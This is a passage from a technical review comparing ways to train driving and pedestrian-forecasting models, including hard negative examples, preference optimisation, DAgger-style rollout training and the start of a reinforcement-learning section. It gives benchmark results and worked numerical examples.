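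Zhang and colleagues tested the losses separately on navhard, the two-stage NAVSIM test set. All the variants with extra training started from the same pretrained model.

| Training | EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 37.7 |
| Extra training without negatives | 38.2 |
| Extra training with repulsion | 39.1 |
| Extra training with ranking | 38.8 |
| Extra training with both | 40.4 |

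The right baseline is 38.2, because that model also had the extra training. Repulsion alone adds 0.9 points, ranking alone adds 0.6, and together they add 2.2, more than the sum of the separate gains. Rosin and colleagues saw a similar effect with obstacles for pedestrians, where a contrastive loss helped more when a second loss acted directly on the output.

The size of the combined gain is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues compared settings on navhard itself. NAVSIM has no separate validation set for comparing them. They varied the learning rate and the weights of the two losses one at a time, and the published setting scored highest each time. The six alternatives scored between 39.0 and 39.8, so part of the lead may come from choosing the setting that happened to suit this test. The worst alternative still beat the control, but by only 0.8 points. NegWAM also beat the control at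 every training length they tried from 10,000 to 30,000 steps, although they ran NegWAM with three random seeds and the control with only one.

### Better road-keeping, but not fewer collisions

The next table breaks down the total score to show what improved. It covers NegWAM, DriveWAM, the published model whose design and training NegWAM follows, and BeyondDrive, which Zhang and colleagues rebuilt on their own network with the original code and negatives. The collision column scores avoiding at-fault collisions, and the road column scores staying on the drivable area. Higher is better in every column. The second stage starts from positions near where the human driver was 4 seconds later.

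| Model | EPDMS | Collisions, stage 1 | Collisions, stage 2 | Road, stage 1 | Road, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveWAM | 37.7 | 96.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 75.8 |
| BeyondDrive, rebuilt | 38.8 | 96.6 | 81.2 | 93.1 | 77.7 |
| NegWAM | 40.4 | 96.6 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 78.0 |

NegWAM's collision scores are slightly below DriveWAM's in both stages. Much of its gain comes from staying on the road, where its score is 5.7 points higher in the first stage. On navtest, the easier test set, the collision score also falls, from 98.4 to 98.1, while the road score rises from 96.7 to 98.4. BeyondDrive has a lower total score but is the only one of the three to improve on DriveWAM's collision score in the second stage.

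The mining rule may explain this. Beside a kerb, moving less than a metre from the expert's path can easily take a wheel off the road, but many collisions need a larger departure. Both failures get the same label, an EPDMS of zero, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many negatives of each kind they found. If most were off-road paths, the model would mainly have learned to stay on the road.

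One of their failure cases fits this account. The human driver overtook a stopped car on the left, but NegWAM drove straight on and hit it, while DriveWAM slowed down and stopped behind it. Suppose the overtaking path moves 3 metres sideways at a steady rate over 4 seconds. A path straight on at the same speed is 1.7 metres away on average, which exceeds the mining rule's one-metre limit, so the rule would never select it as a negative. The limit keeps the comparisons hard, but it also excludes crashes caused by choosing the wrong manoeuvre.

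NegWAM's closed-loop lead over DriveWAM on HUGSIM comes entirely from the easy scenarios, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. The score fell from 16.1 to 15.8 in medium scenarios, from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard ones and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme ones. BeyondDrive's published results vary less with difficulty. It completed 76.8% of the route in easy scenarios, 43.0% in medium and 35.5% in hard, whereas NegWAM completed 90.3%, 32.8% and 31.2%. The two results may come from different base models, so the negative examples alone may not account for the difference.

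Wang and colleagues also added BeyondDrive to LTF, the planner that did badly when Cao and colleagues moved the car off its path, and reached a PDMS of 89.7. Shang and colleagues list the ordinary LTF at 83.8, but the two versions may differ in other ways. *ReWorld* improved its base model's PDMS from 89.1 to 90.4. Most of the change was again in staying on the road (97.1 to 98.2), with very little in collisions (99.0 to 99.1). That gain comes from the whole training programme, which uses negatives only in its last stage.

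### Training on preferences

Repulsion requires a measure of distance from the negative example. A model that chooses from a fixed list of paths can instead lower the negative example's probability. Shang and colleagues do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for language models. DPO trains the model on pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one.

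Their model gives a probability to each of 8,192 paths, which they obtained by grouping similar human trajectories. Let $\pi$ be the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of the model from before preference training, $a_w$ the chosen path and $a_l$ the rejected one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

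where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen path and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss is also 0.63 if the chosen path becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. Both paths then lose probability to other paths, which may be better or worse. Shang and colleagues limit this shift by adding a term that penalises drift from the reference model and by continuing to train on the loss from an earlier stage.

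In that earlier stage, the model learns a target probability for every path on the list, based on the path's closeness to the human's path and its PDMS. The model scored 82.5 when trained only on closeness, 87.2 when trained only on PDMS, and 88.8 when trained on both. Preference training then raised the score to 90.0, a much smaller gain than the one from adding PDMS to the target. The model trained only on PDMS made the most progress along the route but had more at-fault collisions than the one trained only on closeness, so a safety score isn't a good substitute for demonstrations.

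For each pair, Shang and colleagues sample 1,024 paths from the current model and choose the one that best matches the combined target. They tried three ways of picking the rejected path. Rejecting the path with the lowest combined score gave a PDMS of 89.3. Rejecting the path closest to the chosen one, among those with a PDMS below 0.3, gave 89.7. Rejecting the path closest to the human's, also among those with a PDMS below 0.3, gave 90.0. Using unsafe paths close to the human's instead of the lowest-scoring paths therefore accounted for 0.7 points of the 1.2-point gain from preference training.

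Unlike NegWAM, the best version also reduced collisions, raising the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 97.9 to 98.5. This may be because its negatives come from paths to which the model itself assigns high probability, with no one-metre limit. But the models, losses and test sets also differ.

The evidence from live closed-loop simulation is weaker. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 simulated routes, the full method successfully completed 30.6%, against 30.0% for the best of the other models listed, a difference of one or two routes. Shang and colleagues give no Bench2Drive result for their model without preference training.

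### Negatives from real driving

The methods so far treat the human's path as safe and look for unsafe paths near it. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) also uses recordings in which the human driver was in danger. If the time to collision falls below a threshold at any point in the next few seconds, the recorded path becomes the negative example. A program then builds a safe alternative along the centre of the lane by trying different patterns of acceleration and braking and keeping the one with the highest PDMS.

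This produces a safe and a dangerous path for the same situation, so the model learns both what to do and what to avoid. The model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text as input and outputs written reasoning and a path. In the negative examples, the input text includes the dangerous path and an analysis of what went wrong, and the model must output the safe path. Half of the examples at this stage are ordinary driving. A later reinforcement learning stage uses both paths as reference points.

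Tian and colleagues report a PDMS of 89.1, 1.3% better than their model without negative data, and a collision rate of 3.36% on the accident dataset DeepAccident. The safe alternatives stay in the middle of the lane and differ only in speed, so a model can learn from them to brake earlier but not to swerve around an obstacle.

*SpanVLA* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar kind of model on good, bad and recovery behaviour. According to Tian and colleagues, its data include real takeovers, in which a human driver takes control from the automated system. A takeover can supply both halves of a pair without a simulator, because it shows what the system was doing and how the human corrected it. It also starts in a state the automated system reached by itself, which makes it more relevant to closed-loop errors than a negative built around normal human driving.

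In the navhard comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SpanVLA scored 40.1, almost the same as NegWAM. SpanVLA had a higher second-stage score for avoiding at-fault collisions (86.9 against 79.2) and a higher road score (84.3 against 78.0), but NegWAM offset this mainly by making more progress along the route. SpanVLA uses several cameras and NegWAM uses one, so the recovery data may explain only part of SpanVLA's safety advantage.

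### When the labels are wrong

A hard negative lies close to good behaviour, so a labelling mistake can easily teach the model to avoid a safe path. The kind of mistake depends on how safety is judged. Suppose a car is 9 metres behind a lorry, closing at 5 metres a second, and about to change lanes. Its time to collision is 1.8 seconds, so a threshold of 2 seconds would mark normal overtaking as dangerous. In NegWAM's simulations, the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths, so a path where the car pulls out slightly earlier may count as a crash even though the driver behind would have slowed down.

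Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, tested how much such labels matter. Their model samples 512 paths that the car could physically follow, gives each a cost between 0 and 100, and builds its plan from the cheap ones. Training compares the cost $C_i$ of each path with the cost $C^*$ of the expert's:

$$v_i = \max(0,\; C^* - C_i + m_i)$$

The required margin $m_i$ grows with the distance from the expert's path and rises sharply if the path collides or leaves the road. Suppose the expert's path has a cost of 20 and a nearby path has a cost of 35. If the nearby path is safe and its margin is 5, it adds nothing to the loss, but if it collides and its margin is 40, it adds 25.

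They varied the source of the collision labels and the number of paths used per scene, training on either the single path with the largest $v_i$ or the average over the 32 largest. The table gives the collision rates on nuScenes, averaged over horizons of 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

| Source of the collision labels | Largest $v_i$ only | 32 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded future | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Most likely predicted future | 0.08% | 0.13% |
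| Several predicted futures | 0.13% | 0.07% |

Using more negatives improved the results when the labels took several possible futures into account, but worsened them when the labels relied on one prediction. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that a single prediction gives noisy labels, and that averaging over many negatives then gives too much weight to paths that are unsafe only in that one future. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the difference between 0.07% and 0.13% is only about four frames out of roughly 6,000, from a little under an hour of test recordings at two frames a second.

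Their comparison of margins rests on more data, because they also ran it on 2.58 hours of driving in Germany that the model had not trained on. The collision rate there was 1.71% when the margin depended only on distance from the expert, 1.48% when it depended only on collisions and leaving the road, and 0.68% when it depended on all three. The version without distance was best at separating safe from unsafe paths, but its plans collided more than twice as often as those of the full version. As with *DriveDPO*'s model trained only on PDMS, separating safe from unsafe paths wasn't enough without also strongly favouring normal driving. These tests are open-loop, so they don't show whether the advantage would last once the car followed its own plans.

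Even with better labels, training still depends on the safety checker. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that PDMS is a fixed formula and can't capture every risk. A checker also can't detect a danger that is missing from its data, such as a person hidden behind a van. Developers can reduce the risk of overfitting to the formula by mining unsafe trajectories with one checker and testing the model with another, and by reading the collision and road scores separately.

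### Whether the negatives match the model's mistakes

A negative example has little effect on a model that would never have produced it. The paths that the base model generated for one scene differed by only 2 centimetres, while most of NegWAM's negatives are more than half a metre from the expert's path. Repulsion changes the model only in scenes where its closely grouped predictions lie well off the expert's path, towards a negative. Zhang and colleagues also note that their fixed list gives no direct training on rare manoeuvres missing from it.

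Shang and colleagues sample the rejected paths from the current model, which makes the paths more relevant and lets them change as the model improves. This works for their model because it spreads its probability over thousands of different paths. A model that nearly always outputs the same path needs another source of variety, such as BeyondDrive's generator.

Even well-matched negative paths usually start from the wrong states, because NegWAM, BeyondDrive and DriveDPO all build them around recorded scenes, in which a competent driver has kept the car in a good position. A path that leads off the road from the middle of the lane differs from one that starts with the car already a metre to the side and pointing the wrong way. The navhard results suggest that learning to avoid the first kind only partly helps a model avoid the second. NegWAM improved DriveWAM's road score by 5.7 points from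 the recorded starting positions but by only 2.2 points in the second stage, even though the lower starting score left much more room for improvement there.

A developer can measure the mismatch by running the model in closed loop and saving every planned path that fails the safety check. For each failed path, the developer finds the closest negative example from training scenes with similar speeds, road shapes and positions in the lane. If most of the failures have no close match, adding more negatives from the same recordings is unlikely to prevent them.

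## Training on the model's own rollouts

Negative examples built around recorded scenes show a model which paths to avoid from a good position, but not how to recover from a bad one. The main alternative is to run the model, collect the states it reaches, and train it on the correct movement from each. This makes the training inputs much closer to those it receives in closed loop, but the method needs a source of correct movements for those states.

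### DAgger step by step

DAgger gets the right movement by asking the expert. Ross and colleagues set out the algorithm in a few lines:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any model $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, share control between the expert and the current model. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$, and the model $\hat\pi_i$ acts otherwise.
3. Run this mixture for several episodes of $T$ steps and save every state $s$ that it visits.
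4. Ask the expert for the right action $\pi^*(s)$ in each of these states, whoever was in control there.
5. Add the new pairs $(s, \pi^*(s))$ to $\mathcal{D}$, which still holds the pairs from all earlier rounds.
6. Train the next model, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$ by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ rounds, keep the model that does best in validation.

Usually $\beta_1$ is 1, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta_i$ is 0 in every later round, so the model always acts and the expert only supplies labels.

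Ross and colleagues tested this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. Extra laps driven by the human expert could not replace these, because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the recordings never showed what to do that close to one. DAgger's later rounds added this situation to the training data, along with the expert's action. Mario got slightly further when the expert acted some of the time ($\beta_i = 0.5^{\,i-1}$), averaging 3,030 against 2,980 with the model in sole control, on stages about 4,250 long.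 Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert freed Mario when he got stuck, so the data contained fewer copies of the same scene.

### Why nobody can ask a pedestrian

A forecaster's expert is the person in the recording, who can't be asked to label new states. Someone else could label them, but without knowing where the pedestrian was going or how much room that pedestrian likes to leave, they would be describing their own behaviour. The number of labels is also a problem, because one 12-step rollout for each of the 2,206 pedestrians in ETH and UCY produces 26,472 states, and every new round of DAgger produces as many again. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues also consider human queries infeasible at scale for simulated traffic (*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, 2024).

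A program can act as the expert if a simulator is available. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) does this for a camera-based driving model in the simulator CARLA, and takes into account whether the expert can still resolve the situation before handing it control. But the method needs the simulator to produce both the off-course states and the matching camera images, so it is hard to apply to real recordings. A navigation program could also label the states for pedestrians, but the forecaster would then learn to predict the program's behaviour instead of people's.

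### The recorded future as a substitute

In some tasks, the recorded data already contains every answer DAgger would need from an expert. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, where a model reads a word one letter at a time and uses its previous guess as an input. Accuracy was 82% when the model read each letter separately, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. No expert was needed because an "e" is still an "e" even if the model misread the letter before it.

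Movement is different, since the right next step depends on where the walker is now. But if the walker is only slightly off course, the next recorded position is still a sensible place to go. A method called Data as Demonstrator (DaD), which Zhang and colleagues describe as DAgger without an expert, uses this fact. It runs the model to a predicted position $\hat{s}_t$ and changes the target movement accordingly:

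$$\text{ordinary cloning: } s_{t+1} - s_t \qquad\qquad \text{DaD: } s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_t$$

Suppose the recorded person moves 50 centimetres forward in the next step, and the model's last prediction was 10 centimetres too far to the right. The new target is 50 centimetres forward and 10 centimetres to the left. A model that learned this perfectly would correct its whole offset at every step, so the factor $a$ from the drift example would be zero and errors would not build up.

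### Predict, drift, predict again

Yadav and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict several 6-second paths at once. One training example works like this. The model predicts five candidate paths from a recorded state, and training picks the one closest to the recording. The car follows that candidate for 2 seconds, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths. The model then predicts again from wherever the car ended up, and the loss compares this prediction with the last 4 seconds of the recording. After another 2 seconds of driving, a third prediction has 2 seconds left to match. If $T_{\text{sim}}$ is the replanning period in steps, the loss on positions is

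$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \lambda_n \sum_{t=nT_{\text{sim}}+1}^{T} -\log p_\theta\big(s_t \mid \text{state after } n \text{ executed segments},\ m^*\big)$$

where $m^*$ is the candidate chosen at the start and $\lambda_n$ weights each prediction. The term with $n=0$ is ordinary open-loop training, and the others teach the model to return. Only the first prediction trains the confidence scores, because by the second one the choice of candidate has already been made.

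The third ingredient, which is easy to overlook in the code, is that the program stops gradients from flowing back through the executed positions before they become part of the next input. To see why this might matter, let $x_1$ be the car's sideways offset after the first segment, and suppose that the second prediction ends at $x_2 = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.10$ metres. The recorded path is at zero.

With the gradient stopped, the first prediction only has to minimise $x_1^2$. It aims for zero, the second prediction misses by 10 centimetres, and training can only reduce that error by improving the second prediction. If gradients flow through the transition, the first prediction has to minimise

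$$x_1^2 + (0.8\,x_1 + 0.10)^2$$

which is smallest at $x_1 = -0.05$. The model now steps 5 centimetres to the wrong side in advance, so that its later error brings it to 6 centimetres instead of 10. The total loss falls from 0.0100 to 0.0061, but the trick only works if the car replans at the moment it did in training. Yadav and colleagues describe this as regretting a mistake instead of rectifying it, which explains the paper's title.

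### How much it helped

This method was compared with ordinary training on three driving datasets, with five training runs per method. One of the datasets, DeepScenario, consists of drone recordings of busy junctions. The table gives percentages from closed-loop tests with log replay. In the 6-second setting, the car follows a single prediction to the end of the test.

| Dataset | Replanning period | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, rollouts | Off-road, ordinary | Off-road, rollouts |
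|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 6 s | 2.97 | 2.96 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 2.49 | 2.38 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| nuScenes | 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.08 | 5.65 | 1.86 |
| DeepScenario | 6 s | 2.23 | 1.90 | 7.26 | 6.03 |
| DeepScenario | 2 s | 1.75 | 1.33 | 5.64 | 4.72 |
| DeepScenario | 0.5 s | 4.46 | 2.92 | 22.28 | 8.62 |
| Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 1.64 | 1.69 | 11.76 | 11.99 |
| Argoverse 2 | 2 s | 1.98 | 1.87 | 13.66 | 13.13 |
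| Argoverse 2 | 0.5 s | 2.84 | 2.35 | 16.67 | 15.07 |

When the model replanned every half second, training on rollouts reduced collisions by 22% on nuScenes, 35% on DeepScenario and 17% on Argoverse 2, and reduced the off-road rate by 67%, 61% and 10% respectively. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, models trained with and without rollouts were almost equally safe when the car followed one prediction without replanning, so the gain at short replanning periods comes from handling feedback better rather than from better forecasts in general. The Argoverse 2 result is the least certain because the collision rate varied by about 0.3 points between runs.

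Training on rollouts made the nuScenes model less vulnerable to its own errors. Replanning every half-second instead of every 6 seconds added only 0.12 points to its collision rate, compared with 0.98 points for the ordinary model. On the other two datasets, rollout training removed only about half of the added collisions. Even on nuScenes, replanning more often helped only up to a point. In tests by Yadav and Meisen with the same kind of training, the collision rate was 2.38% with replanning every 2 seconds and 2.24% with replanning every second, but rose to 3.08% with replanning every half-second.

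### The two ablations

The first ablation changes which candidate learns from a drifted state. In the main method, the candidate that caused the drift learns to correct it, which makes the training on-policy. The off-policy version picks the closest candidate again after each segment, so a candidate for going straight may learn from a state that the candidate for turning left produced.

With replanning every half second, on-policy training led to fewer collisions than off-policy training, 3.08% against 3.50%. But off-policy training led to clearly fewer at 2 seconds, the period used in training (1.92% against 2.38%), and slightly fewer at 6 seconds. Its forecasts were less accurate, with an endpoint error for the single prediction of 7.60 metres against 6.96 at 2 seconds, and 12.51 against 7.88 at half a second. The car also left the road more often at every replanning period with off-policy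 training. A car that strays from the recorded path can avoid replayed traffic by chance, which may partly explain the lower collision rates, though Yadav and colleagues didn't test this. The evidence that on-policy training improves accuracy and keeps the car on the road is good, but the evidence that it reduces collisions is mixed.

In the second ablation, Yadav and colleagues let gradients flow through the executed positions. They trained models with replanning periods of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds and tested each at many periods. With gradients flowing, every model had its lowest collision rate at the period it had trained with, but with gradients stopped, the models did better at shorter periods they had never trained with.

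In Yadav and Meisen's tests of a model trained at a replanning period of 2 seconds, stopping the gradients raised collisions by 12% at that period and by 6% to 7% at longer ones, but lowered them by 25% at 1.5 seconds, 37% at 1 second and 23% at half a second. They attribute this pattern to information about the recorded future leaking into the drifted inputs, whereas Yadav and colleagues attribute it to the shortcut in the numerical example. Either explanation would make the model depend on its training period, so the experiment doesn't show which is right. A developer who knows that the replanning period will never change might reasonably keep the gradients.

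### Other ways to use rollouts

Several related methods come from traffic simulation, where one model moves every agent. Zhang and colleagues introduced CAT-K, short for "closest among top K". *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses rollouts to train models with several candidate paths. RoaD (2026) applies guided rollouts to models with continuous outputs. Yadav and Meisen add simulated neighbours to this method, and Hwang and colleagues replace the recorded path with a different kind of target. *Lao Siji*, by Gao and colleagues, returns to DAgger, with a program as the teacher.

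| Method | What the training rolls out | Target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | The likely movement closest to the recording, at every step | Return to the recorded path | Collisions of a driving model fell from 5.68% to 4.22% |
| RoaD | Many samples, keeping those near the recording | The retained rollouts themselves | Realism rose from 0.7836 to 0.7856 |
| UniMM | The candidate closest to the recording | The recorded future | Realism of 0.7829, against 0.7814 for the token model SMART |
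| Yadav and Meisen | The car and some of its neighbours | The recorded future | Collisions on nuScenes fell from 2.74% to 2.00% with 1-second replanning |
| Flow-ERD | Free samples for all agents | The distribution of recorded movement | Realism rose from 0.7836 to 0.7876 |
| *Lao Siji* | The car, until its first failure | A teacher's path back to the lane | Driving score rose from 0.77 to 0.91 |

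The results aren't directly comparable. The realism scores come from Hwang and colleagues, who tested RoaD and their own method, Flow-ERD, on the same base model. Collisions are only one of several components of these scores.

CAT-K works with SMART, a traffic model that chooses each agent's next half-second from a list of 2,048 short movements, called tokens. Suppose the recorded car turns left, but the model gives going straight a probability of 0.6, left 0.3 and right 0.1. A free rollout would usually go straight, and the recorded path would then be across the junction, too far away to be a useful target. With $K=2$, CAT-K considers the two most likely tokens and executes the one that ends closer to the recording, so the car turns left, with a small error where the token doesn't match the recording. The model is then trained to predict whichever of the 2,048 tokens best returns the car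 to the recorded path. With $K=1$ the rollout follows the model's first choice, and with $K=2{,}048$ it follows the recording almost exactly, so the training is ordinary cloning again.

Guiding the rollouts made a large difference to realism. The model scored 0.7581 on a local test before this training, and CAT-K with $K=32$ raised the score to 0.7616. Sampling freely from the five most likely tokens lowered it to 0.6478, and discarding the samples that strayed too far only raised it to 0.6860.

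The benefit of CAT-K is less clear for the separate driving model, which controls one car. CAT-K reduced collisions from 5.68% to 4.22%, but following the model's most likely choice reduced them to 4.33%, a difference of about one collision across the 880 test scenes. The unguided version left the road more often, in 1.38% of cases compared with 0.35% for CAT-K. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mode averaging, since unguided rollouts train every candidate to head for the one recorded path.

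Yadav and colleagues call their rollouts unguided, but in effect they guide each one once, at the start, whereas CAT-K does so every half-second. Before the car moves, their training picks the candidate closest to the recording, so the car usually starts the right manoeuvre. Each rollout also lasts only 4 seconds, and ordinary open-loop examples remain in the loss throughout. Their results therefore need not contradict the poor results with free sampling.

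Guidance can leak information about the future into the model's input, a drawback that Lin and colleagues analyse in detail. Suppose the car replans every half-second, and training always executes the candidate that best matches the next 4 seconds of the recording. The half-second just executed then depends on what the recorded car did later. A slight drift to the left in the input can reveal that the car is about to turn left, and the model may learn to rely on this hint, which doesn't exist in use. The remedy is to choose the candidate that best matches the recording over only the half-second that the car will execute.

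This creates a second mismatch if the loss chooses which candidate to train by comparing the full path. Lin and colleagues therefore use the half-second comparison for both choices, but still train the chosen candidate's path over the full horizon. Yadav and colleagues choose their candidate by comparing all 6 seconds, so the same kind of leak could affect their training. Their gains in closed-loop tests suggest that any harm is limited.

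Lin and colleagues also point out that many token models already train on something like rollouts. To convert a recording into tokens, software picks the nearest token, moves the agent to where that token ends, and picks the next one from there. Rounding errors put the agent slightly off its recorded path, and each new token partly corrects them. This might be one reason token models did well in closed loop before anyone deliberately trained them on rollouts.

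### Matching a distribution

Flow-ERD avoids choosing a path for each drifted state. From a recorded starting scene, the model moves all agents for 2 seconds and replans every half-second. Training then asks whether movements like these are more common in its rollouts than in real traffic. A frozen copy of the model from before this stage stands in for real traffic, and a second network learns what the current rollouts look like. The difference between the two tells the training which way to shift each movement. In symbols, it minimises

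$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta^{\text{rollout}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}\big) - \gamma\,\text{Ent}\big(p_\theta^{\text{rollout}}\big)$$

The first term is large when the rollouts contain movements that are rare in the data. On its own, it can also make the model drop unusual but valid behaviour, such as U-turns. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards variety.

Hwang and colleagues measured variety by the typical distance between rollouts of the same scene. Their base model scored 0.1858. RoaD reduced this to 0.1639 and Flow-ERD without the second term reduced it to 0.1684, while Flow-ERD with a small $\gamma$ kept it at 0.1828, with a realism of 0.7869. Most of the gain in realism was in speeds and accelerations. The interaction part of the realism score, which includes collisions, barely changed, from 0.8096 to 0.8099 with the small $\gamma$. Flow-ERD is therefore good evidence that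 training on rollouts needn't narrow a model's behaviour, but weak evidence about the effect on collisions.

### When the recorded path is a bad target

A wrong turn at a junction is the most obvious case, but timing can also go wrong when the car stays in its lane. A recorded car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 5 metres in the next half-second. If the model's car is 1 metre behind, it must average 12 metres a second to reach the next recorded position. If it is 4 metres behind, perhaps because it braked for somebody, it must average 18. Training on that target then teaches the model to accelerate hard after braking.

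An obstacle can also lie between the model and its target. In the pillar example, if the model has drifted to the right of the pillar while the recorded walker passed on the left, the shortest way back to the target goes through the pillar. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a paper on improving driving models after their initial training, makes the general point that the states a model reaches differ in how recoverable they are and can supply noisy corrections.

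Yadav and colleagues checked their results for abrupt corrections, which the model should have learned if the recorded path were often out of reach. Excessive jerk fell from 0.44% to 0.10%, though with a lot of variation between runs, and excessive acceleration rose only from 0.125% to 0.15%. The recorded path seems to be good enough for short rollouts that begin with the right manoeuvre.

Gao and colleagues got a different result with *Lao Siji*, whose rollouts continue until the first failure. Using the human's path as the steering target for drifted states did not measurably change the score. It was also one of four variants based on human recordings, each of which added between 3 and 18 scenes with at-fault failures. Most of these tests used a single training run. Their teacher uses the recording only to find where in the lane the human drove. It then builds a smooth path back to that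 line over 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, choosing the shortest time that keeps sideways acceleration below 4 metres per second squared. The formula for a smooth return implies that, within that limit, a car parallel to its lane could come back from about 2.8 metres in 2 seconds.

The teacher provides no corrected path if the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, or if the return path passes closer to an obstacle than the human did. Five rounds of rollouts added 0.142 to the driving score, most of it in the first two rounds. The samples with corrected paths accounted for most of the gain, since leaving them out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117 (95% interval 0.089 to 0.145). The improvement was largest in turns.

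*OPTED* (2026) also uses a teacher instead of recovery targets derived from recordings, arguing that the targets in a RoaD-style method are hand-made and often unsafe. The teacher, trained by reinforcement learning, labels the states that the model reaches in unconstrained rollouts. With the same training budget, OPTED beat the RoaD-style version on both models tested and raised one model's score from 26.5 to 41.8. Since the rollouts and the targets both changed, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

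### Neighbours who don't react

Most of these methods use log replay in training, so the other cars don't react when the model's car drifts from its recorded path. The model may wrongly learn that a gap always opens at the recorded moment, or that other drivers never brake for it. In *Lao Siji*'s tests, the researchers could compare the car's timing with the human driver's in 35 at-fault front collisions. The car was ahead in 31 of them, typically by 2 seconds, and had reached places where the replayed traffic was still crossing.

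Yadav and Meisen tried to fix this by letting the model move some of the neighbours. They gave each simulated neighbour a point on its recorded path as a goal, to keep its behaviour plausible. With 1-second replanning on nuScenes, the collision rate was 2.74% after ordinary training, 2.24% after training with replayed neighbours, 2.10% with simulated neighbours and 2.00% with a mixture. Most of the improvement came from the car's own rollouts. Yadav and colleagues later reported that the simulated neighbours mostly copied their recorded paths and didn't react to the car, and that the differences were within the variation between runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much real reactions would help.

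Moving all the agents at once, as CAT-K and UniMM do, doesn't fully solve the problem. If one car drifts into another's lane, the second car should brake, but its training target is still the path it took when the lane was clear.

### What it costs

Every extra prediction in a rollout requires another pass through the network. With a 6-second horizon, Yadav and colleagues need two extra predictions per example if the car replans every 2 seconds, and eleven if it replans every half-second. A model that trains with 2-second replanning and still works with half-second replanning avoids most of the extra predictions in training. They also removed part of the network, which cut the computation per prediction by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy.

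Zhang and colleagues limit the computation by using rollouts only at the end of training. On eight large GPUs, they trained SMART for 32 passes through the data at 1.7 hours each, then ran 10 passes of CAT-K at 2.6 hours each. Models that drive from camera images also need a simulator to render what the car would see from its new position. But all the rollouts and training for *Lao Siji* took only about 34 GPU-hours, largely because it started from an already trained driving model and changed only 5% of the parameters.

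### Rollouts and negative examples compared

Rollouts contain the model's own mistakes, so nobody has to guess them in advance. If a predictor tends to drift left in doorways, its rollouts will include that drift, and the examples change as the model improves. Each example also comes with a movement for the model to copy. Negative examples built around recordings usually require someone to guess the mistakes and provide no movement to copy.

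Even on rollouts, matching the recorded path doesn't penalise a drift towards a neighbour more than an equal drift away, whereas a negative example or a collision penalty would. Rollouts also contain few serious situations once the model is fairly good. At a collision rate of 3%, only about 30 of 1,000 rollouts include a collision, and those are the cases where the model is most likely to be unable to return to the recorded path. A program, by contrast, can add synthetic collisions to every scene without running the model.

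Training can combine the two kinds of information by giving a drifted state a corrected path when a safe one exists, and only a penalty when none does. Gao and colleagues trained *Lao Siji* roughly this way, though they mostly assigned whole rounds of rollouts to one treatment or the other. The corrected paths reduced front collisions no more than the penalty had, because the teacher's paths never slowed the car down.

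## Reinforcement learning from simulated collisions

In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives a reward that depends on what happens. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher reward than usual, so no teacher has to supply corrected paths. Every crash is a negative example from a state that the model reached by itself. Because the model also takes other actions in similar states, training can compare the crash with the outcomes of those actions.

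### How one crash changes the model

In state $s_t$, the model takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. Training adds up the rewards that follow to get the return $G_t$. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the return from each state. The difference $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$ is called the advantage, and it is positive if things went better than predicted. A policy-gradient update moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

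$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 10 metres a second, 9 metres from an obstacle. It can still stop, but the model carries on with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2. Carrying on leads to a crash and a return of −1, while braking gives a return of 0.5. The value of the state is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7, so the advantage is −0.3 for carrying on and +1.2 for braking. If the model computes the two probabilities by applying a softmax to two adjustable scores, one gradient step of size 1 lowers the probability of carrying on from 0.8 to 0.71.

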